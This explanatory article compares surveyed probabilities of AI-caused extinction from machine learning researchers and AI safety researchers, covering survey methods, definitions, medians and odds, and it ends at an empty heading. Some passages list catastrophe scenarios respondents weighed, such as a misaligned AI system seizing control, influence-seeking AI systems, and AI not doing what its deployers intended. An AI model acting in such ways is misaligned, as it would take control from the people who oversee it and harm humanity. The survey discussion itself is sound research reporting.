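# Extinction estimates from AI safety researchers and from machine learning researchers

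## What is being compared, and what do the numbers measure?

Since 2016, several groups have asked researchers how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Machine learning researchers, meaning people who have recently published in the main AI conferences and journals, whatever their specialty, have given a median (middle) answer of about 5%. AI safety researchers, who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI through technical research, governance or strategy, have given medians from 10% to 30%.

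The lower figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people to the 2023 round. Surveys of safety researchers are far smaller. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 responses, collected mostly through organisations that study long-term AI risk. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers in 2020, and one of them posted the main results in a comment under Bensinger's. The most recent, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), covers 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field.

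| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, main extinction question | 1,321 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021, question 1 | 44 | Future drastically worse for want of technical safety research | None | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021, question 2 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | None | 30% |
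| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which its organisers choose whom to invite. For ESPAI in 2023, the frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records that the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%. For the 2026 survey, the frame was the attendance list of one event. The two populations overlap, since some safety researchers publish at the six venues, but the overlap is probably small. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, notes that only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, and she treats that figure as a rough ceiling on the share of safety researchers among them. ESPAI therefore surveys the whole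 field, including some safety researchers.

### What a survey probability is

No one can compute the chance of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones. A respondent who writes "5%" is expressing a personal degree of belief, which is roughly how strongly they would bet on the outcome if such a bet could be settled. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

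Most ESPAI respondents gave their number once, in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape how AI develops. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most people who answer are "performing a careful risk analysis". Safety researchers have usually spent longer on the subject, but many of Bensinger's respondents remarked that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change if they thought for longer.

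So the 5% and 25% figures measure opinion rather than the risk itself, but they can still be informative. Grace argues that even rough guesses refute a claim people used to make with confidence, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

In severe disempowerment, unlike extinction, humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts asked for a single probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction.

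Existential catastrophe is broader still. The 2020 survey used a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligent life from Earth either dies out early or permanently and drastically loses its potential to develop in a desirable way. The organisers said this includes a world in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

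Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, a further 6% chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines, and a further 7% chance that a human dictatorship uses AI to entrench itself permanently. With the same beliefs, she should answer 2% if asked about extinction, 8% if asked AI Impacts' question, and 15% if asked about existential catastrophe.

Some respondents distinguish between extinction and loss of human control. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw "a significant chance of permanent human disempowerment". In the comments under that survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying those figures gives about a 9% chance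 of extinction from such a takeover.

The terms also have blurry boundaries. Another of the safety leaders would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans of today's kind around. People also differ on how large a loss is "drastic". Bensinger would call the loss of a tenth of humanity's total potential an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of that potential remains. Two people with identical expectations could give quite different answers for that reason alone.

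### Conditions and deadlines

A conditional estimate is a probability that holds on the assumption that something else happens. In ESPAI the assumption is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An unconditional estimate also has to allow for the possibility that HLMI never comes:

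P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe | HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe | no HLMI)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone might think that HLMI has a 60% chance of ever arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and that AI short of HLMI poses almost no such danger. Their conditional estimate would be 10% and their unconditional estimate about 6%. The two estimates are close for people who regard advanced AI as nearly inevitable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. One of Bensinger's respondents put the chance of humans achieving it at about 94%, so the two estimates would differ little for that respondent.

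AI Impacts asked for both conditional and unconditional estimates. Every respondent had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The separate questions about extinction or disempowerment did not require that assumption. Dietterich objected in Scientific American that not every AI researcher takes the arrival of HLMI for granted, and that almost any answer to the conditional questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. His objection is a fair warning against quoting a conditional figure as if it were unconditional. It has less force against the 5% figure, because the 2023 median was 5% on both the conditional question and the main extinction question, which does not mention HLMI.

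The deadline in a question also affects the estimate. In a survey from the 2020s, a person with consistent beliefs can't give a higher probability to a catastrophe before 2100 than to one within 100 years, or a higher probability to one within 100 years than to one ever happening. The size of the differences depends on when the person expects dangerous AI to appear. In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the median was 10% with no deadline and 5% for the next 50 years.

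### Medians, means and odds

Suppose two groups of five people give extinction estimates. Group A's estimates are 1%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 60%, and group B's are 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 90%. The median is the middle estimate, so it is 5% for A and 25% for B. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of people, so it is 16% for A and 34% for B.

A few high answers can raise the mean a lot. If the most worried member of group A moved from 60% to 95%, the group's mean would rise from 16% to 23% and its median would stay at 5%. People who write 0% or 1% may mean a tiny fraction of a percent, but correcting their answers would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

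The median is also easy to misread. In the 2016 ESPAI, the middle respondent gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% chance. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead reported that 5% of the experts predicted such an outcome. Those are very different findings: in 2023, 58% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least 5% likely.

It often helps to compare two probabilities as odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Dividing the larger odds by the smaller gives an odds ratio of 19/3, or about 6.3.

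| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 6.3 |
| Mean | 16% | 34% | 18 points | 2.7 |

Percentage points are a poor guide near zero. A move from 1% to 5% looks trivial beside a move from 40% to 60%, but it multiplies the odds by 5.2, compared with only 2.3 for the larger-looking move. Ratios of probabilities depend on whether people estimate the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. Group B's median of 25% for catastrophe is five times group A's 5%, but the equivalent medians for avoiding it are 75% and 95%, which look close. The odds ratio is 6.3 either way. It also describes the strength of evidence needed to change an estimate: to move from 5% to 25%, a person would need to see something about six times as likely to occur in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

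The invented groups resemble the real ones. The mean answer to ESPAI's main extinction question was 16.2%, and the mean among the safety leaders was 34.1%. The odds ratio between the two surveys is therefore about 2.7 using means, compared with 6.3 using medians. The means understate the gap between typical members of the two groups because a minority of very worried machine learning researchers raises ESPAI's mean to three times its median.

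### Why the comparison matters

People cite both sets of figures as the view of "the experts". In January 2024, news outlets ran headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Higher numbers reached the public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted an accusation that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described lawmakers and investors suddenly facing odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Scribner points out that some people who quote such odds mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

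*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and presents this as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of campaigners. But a researcher could support a slowdown while giving almost any probability of extinction, so a result like this doesn't show how far apart the two groups' estimates are.

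### Where a gap could come from

The safety researchers' medians of 10% to 30% correspond to odds about 2 to 8 times as high as those for ESPAI's 5%. The gap can disappear when the comparison uses a different ESPAI question. When AI Impacts asked specifically about human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, the same as in the 2020 survey of safety researchers.

Part of the gap may come from the surveys' questions, which differ in the outcome they ask about, the deadline, the causes they include and how respondents enter a number. Part may come from the samples, which depend on whom the organisers invited and who replied. The rest would be real disagreement, which would remain if everyone in both populations answered the same question on the same day.

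Even when two surveys use nearly the same wording, it is hard to separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of how and when they were asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of putting a lightly adapted version of ESPAI's main question to the audience of a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the difference from ESPAI's results to a self-selected audience, a different population, an added parenthesis in the question, answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

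Differences between survey questions can make a disagreement look smaller or larger than it is. The safety leaders' 25% estimate covers only the years to 2100, while ESPAI's 5% has no deadline. If the questions differed in no other way, using the same time period for both would leave the gap at least as wide.

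## What have surveys of machine learning researchers found?

Most of the evidence on machine learning researchers' estimates comes from ESPAI. AI Impacts has used nearly the same questions in every round, so the answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023 are fairly easy to compare. Other teams have surveyed the field, but their questions differ from ESPAI's, and one of the largest surveys included no questions asking for probabilities.

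### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

In 2016 and 2022, the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at two large conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2016, 259 people answered the question about when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the larger second round. The organisers listed everyone who had published at the two conferences in 2021 and split the list at random with another team running a separate survey. They contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between June and August 2022.

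For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three conferences and a journal: the International Conference on Learning Representations, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This time they wrote to every author they could reach, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. They report that 58% of the participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and that the views of this group closely matched those of the full sample. The added venues therefore probably distort comparisons with earlier years very little.

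The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the organisers did not want people's opinions about danger to influence whether they took part. In 2022, AI Impacts also introduced the questionnaire neutrally, as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence", and asked people for their "current best guesses".

Before the main 2023 survey, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 1,003 people chosen at random, and nothing to another 1,003. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the people it had first invited without payment. It also sent at least four reminders.

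No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. At several points the survey software showed each person one randomly chosen version of a question, which kept the survey short and let the organisers check whether the wording mattered. Because of the random assignment, the groups should have held similar views beforehand, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. In the 2022 round, however, people who had taken part in 2016, or in a 2019 survey by another team, received the versions they had seen before, so that the organisers could follow the same people over time.

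In 2023, the survey software randomly selected about a quarter of respondents to see the question about extinction within a century and showed the others a different version, so only 655 people answered the question about a century. This number is often misread as a sign that three-quarters of the sample refused to answer. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

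### The questions about catastrophe

The question about the long-run impact of HLMI, with its five possible outcomes, went to every respondent and has appeared in every round. It began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents were then asked "how positive or negative" they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The survey's earlier definition of HLMI included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI would count as existing once someone could build it, even if nobody used it.

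The example beside the "extremely bad" option was human extinction, but a respondent could have had other disasters in mind. To find out more, the organisers added direct questions about extinction in 2022. Each person saw only one version. All the versions began "What probability do you put on" and contained the words "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

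| Version | Cause | Deadline | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | "future AI advances" | None | 2022 |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 2023 |

About half of the 2023 respondents received the main version, and about a quarter received each of the others. These questions came at the end of the survey, while the question about long-run impact came near the beginning.

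### Results from 2016 to 2023

| Question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 5% | 14% |
| Main extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 5% | 15.7% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 10% | 20.5% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | Not asked | Not asked |

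The 2022 medians for the extinction questions came from small groups, with 149 answers to the main version and 162 to the version about loss of control, so a few unusual respondents could have shifted the results. The 2023 groups were several times larger and produced the same medians, with means that differed by about a point or less. That is good evidence that the 2022 figures were not just due to chance in who answered. It also makes chance a poor explanation for the higher median on loss of control, which is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome.

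The question on long-run impact has the longest record. The table below gives the mean probability for each of its five options.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 14% | 9% |

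The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three rounds. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023.

The mean for "extremely bad" rose to 14% in 2022 and then fell back to 9% over the next year, while the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, so estimates might have been expected to rise. The mean answer to the main extinction question hardly changed over the same period, so the drop in the "extremely bad" estimates is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried.

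Expectations about timing did change. In 2016 and 2022, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060. In 2023, they gave the same chance by 2047, 13 years earlier. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, though it might have risen if respondents had thought that a faster arrival would leave too little time to make AI safe.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes. Grace and colleagues point out that a single scale from optimism to pessimism cannot capture such views.

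Respondents also considered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system could pursue its stated objective at the expense of things people care about but failed to specify. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Support for safety research in general was stronger, and the share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

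Yet 55% of those who answered a separate question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently think that most public fears are confused, that Russell's problem is real, and that the chance of disaster is 5%.

The 5% median also held across most groups of respondents. It was the same in universities and industry, and among people who took their first degrees in Europe and North America. Among those who took them in Asia, the median on the extinction questions was 10%. Seniority made little difference. Of respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The lowest share, 48%, was among people who had worked in their current field for 20 years or more.

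### The missing 2024 round

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by mid-2026. The most recent published ESPAI figures are therefore from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Nobody can tell from them whether the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed researchers' minds, or in which direction.

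The most recent survey of safety leaders took place in 2026, years after the most recent survey of machine learning researchers, so part of the difference between the two groups' estimates could reflect events in between.

### A lower estimate in 2019

In 2019, between the first two rounds of ESPAI, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same kind of population. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report the respondents' median probabilities for the long-run impact of HLMI as 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad, and 2% for extremely bad.

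The drop from 5% to 2%, a factor of about 2.6 in odds, is more likely to come from differences in the questions than from a real change of opinion. According to AI Impacts, Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and much of their data is not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Differences in who chose to reply may also have contributed. The ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so for opinion to explain the drop, researchers would have had to become much less worried by 2019 and then return to exactly the earlier figure.

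The 2019 survey still deserves weight because it drew on the same conferences as ESPAI, and its response rate was slightly higher than ESPAI's in 2022 or 2023. Quoting 5% as the view of the field leaves out this survey, which was of similar quality and found less than half that figure.

### Language researchers and the word "plausible"

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process human language. They received 327 responses from a target population of 6,323. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

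People have cited the 36% as a sign of widespread alarm, but the other 64% could equally be cited as a sign of calm. Neither figure is easy to convert into a probability, because one person might call a 5% chance of such a catastrophe plausible while another might reserve that word for something closer to 30%. The item's threshold for severity is also lower than ESPAI's, since an all-out nuclear war could leave many survivors and a chance to rebuild. But the item covers only this century, and only harm from decisions that AI systems make, which would seem to exclude a person using AI to design a weapon.

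The result is compatible with ESPAI's. If language researchers took "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 10%, their 36% would roughly match the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance in 2023. But the survey had no question about what probability counts as "plausible", so the match may be a coincidence.

A smaller survey used an even vaguer question. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% described themselves as somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% as somewhat or extremely pessimistic. This is consistent with the ESPAI, in which 68% of respondents expected more good than bad from HLMI, but it does not help to estimate the probability the professors would give to extinction.

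### The largest survey asked about worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for a probability of catastrophe is the wrong way to learn what they think. They say ESPAI treats respondents as if they had special access to the future, and that its framing "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" in the field. They instead let their own respondents choose the subject by asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

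A team at University College London collected 43,325 papers from four AI categories on arXiv, a repository for research that may not yet have been peer reviewed. The papers covered January 2020 to February 2024, and the team identified 165,226 authors from them. In June 2024 it emailed survey invitations to a random sample of 99,516 of these people, without offering payment. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI received in 2023 but only about 4% of the people invited. The list is also broader than ESPAI's, since it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI methods and social scientists who study the technology. The team published its first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025.

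Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

The 3.4% is a narrow count of the people whose main worry resembles ESPAI's outcome. The team put fears about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories, and someone who wrote that advanced AI might escape human control could have been counted in either. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, since a single answer could fall into more than one of them. Even a broad count that adds the categories for superintelligent or sentient systems and for unspecified fears about safety comes to at most 12%.

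But a person's greatest worry is a poor guide to the probability of extinction they would give. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction could sensibly name AI-generated false information as their greatest worry, because it is already spreading. ESPAI respondents ranked their concerns in a similar way in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by the share who chose "extreme".

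The two surveys therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. ESPAI respondents estimated a chance of extinction that few people would accept from any other technology, and they still had more immediate worries. O'Donovan's respondents named those immediate worries but were not asked to estimate the chance of extinction. Their other answers were also close to ESPAI's. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

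ESPAI's published results include the full range of answers, which is very wide, but headlines about the 5% median hide it. The complaint that ESPAI hides the diversity of opinion is therefore only partly fair. A stronger argument for the open question is that it shows how rarely researchers raise extinction unprompted. A questionnaire that mentions extinction may lead people to give a number to something they had barely considered.

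O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). This suggests that some machine learning researchers put little weight on extinction because they doubt that the necessary technology will ever exist, rather than because they think it would be safe.

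Another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were positive and about 10% were sceptical. Bao and colleagues did not ask for the probability of extinction when sorting them, but their result fits the mixture of hope and worry among ESPAI respondents.

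### What "near 5%" stands for

The three published rounds of ESPAI contain eight medians for extinction or something comparably bad. Six of them are 5%, and the two for loss of control are 10%. The median from Zhang and colleagues is 2%, so the full range is 2% to 10%. The odds at 10% are 5.4 times the odds at 2%, while the odds at the safety leaders' 25% are 6.3 times the odds at ESPAI's 5%. So medians from different surveys of machine learning researchers can differ almost as much as the medians that seem to divide the two professions. ESPAI's means are higher than its medians, ranging from 9% to about 20%.

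It would be a mistake to imagine that most machine learning researchers believe the risk is about 5%. The 2023 answers on extremely bad outcomes from HLMI break down roughly as follows:

| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

Only one in five respondents gave an answer between 5% and 10%. The median falls in that range because large groups answered below and above it. In 2022, a quarter of respondents to this question answered 0%.

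The median is also less stable than its repetition suggests. On the main extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%. On the question about loss of control, 51% gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next, and a fairly large shift can leave it unchanged.

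High estimates are common too. The middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spans 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range is between 0% and the median of 5%, so the top is between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of these machine learning researchers therefore put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 19% or more, about as high as the medians in several surveys of AI safety researchers.

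## What have surveys of AI safety researchers found?

The three main surveys of AI safety researchers since 2020 received only 178 responses in total, and some people may have answered more than one survey. Each survey asked about a different outcome.

### A first estimate in 2008

In July 2008, participants in the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters that might happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

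| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Participants thought AI was less likely than the other four risks to kill a million people, but it tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%, so participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for a billion deaths was 100 times the median for extinction. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

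The conference covered catastrophes of every kind, so its participants were not a sample of AI safety researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians may be lower. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher probability when a question breaks it into separate causes. The 5% estimate is mainly of historical interest. It happens to match ESPAI's later median, but it covers only literal extinction before 2100.

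### Three surveys since 2020

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers who were either independent or at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) responded. The survey asked about an "existential catastrophe due to AI", defined as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes catastrophes that AI causes directly or only contributes to, such as a war that would not have happened without it. Respondents chose a probability from a list ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. The mean was 23% and the median was 10%.

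The organisers also asked respondents for their estimate if AI safety and governance received no more money or work from people sympathetic to longtermism, effective altruism or rationality. These overlapping movements are concerned, respectively, with the far future, doing the most good, and clear reasoning. The median rose from 10% to 25%, so the 10% figure already includes the benefit that respondents expected from future safety work, much of it their own.

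Nine months later, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential AI safety organisation, ran a survey with only two main questions. *Existential risk from AI survey results* says it went to about 117 people. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Forty-four people, or about 38%, answered.

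In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In question 1 the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In question 2 it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them "wanted/intended". Question 1 came with a note to compare the real future with one in which civilisation made an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. Question 1 therefore measures only the part of the danger that more research could remove.

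The means were about 30% for question 1 and 40% for question 2, again above the medians of 20% and 30%. Several respondents explained why their second answer was higher. One, who gave 26% and 66%, thought that developers might ignore or botch a good solution, that safe systems might lose out to more capable ones, or that the problem might have no solution. Another gave 20% and 90%, and wrote that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. A few people gave a higher answer to the first question. One of them gave 73% and 70%, because technical research could also prevent some AI disasters that don't involve systems disobeying their deployers.

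The most recent survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. The organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

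The 2026 question does not mention AI, so the answers cover extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent thought full extinction "fairly hard" and put most of their probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, given who answered, but its share can't be calculated from the survey.

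| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| August 2020 | The same, at any time, with no further help from the three movements | 25% | 32% |
| May 2021 | Future drastically worse for want of technical safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| May 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |
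| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

### What kind of catastrophe do they expect?

The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to find out which disasters safety researchers had in mind. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely it was to have taken each of these forms:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
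- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all control when those systems fail.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Advances in AI lead to a war that causes the catastrophe.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The survey asked about five named scenarios and included an "other" option. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". For every scenario, at least one respondent thought it at least 70% likely to be the cause, so two researchers who both put the total risk at 10% might be worried about quite different events.

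The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals. The median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%, leaving the other 50% for war, misuse and everything else. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the first scenario, the best known of the five. The organisers noted that these respondents might have done so because they thought something else was likely to happen first, rather than because they found the scenario itself less plausible.

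Experts interviewed a few years later held a similar mixture of views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the story of a misaligned AI system taking over, and two explicitly argued against it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what people mean. He thought that if an AI system did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and the chance of AI concentrating wealth and power enough to make extreme inequality permanent at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that untrustworthy AI systems would destroy people's confidence in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover.

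The interviewer also asked for an overall probability of existential catastrophe. Many of the experts had little confidence in their estimates, and many complained that the question was unhelpful. The interviewer had chosen people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, so a median from this group would be weak evidence of what the field thinks. The interviews are better evidence of the range of views, and they show that some people who work on AI safety think a takeover is very unlikely.

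By 2026, many leaders in the field wanted more resources to go to preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 43 of the 59 respondents held this view. Respondents overall leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could regard misaligned AI as the greatest threat and still think that other threats were more neglected.

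The leaders' concern about human takeover also makes their 25% estimate harder to interpret. A permanent dictatorship would leave a few humans in charge and disempower everyone else. Some respondents may have counted that as "permanent human disempowerment", while others may have applied the phrase only to a world run by machines.

### Who gives the higher estimates?

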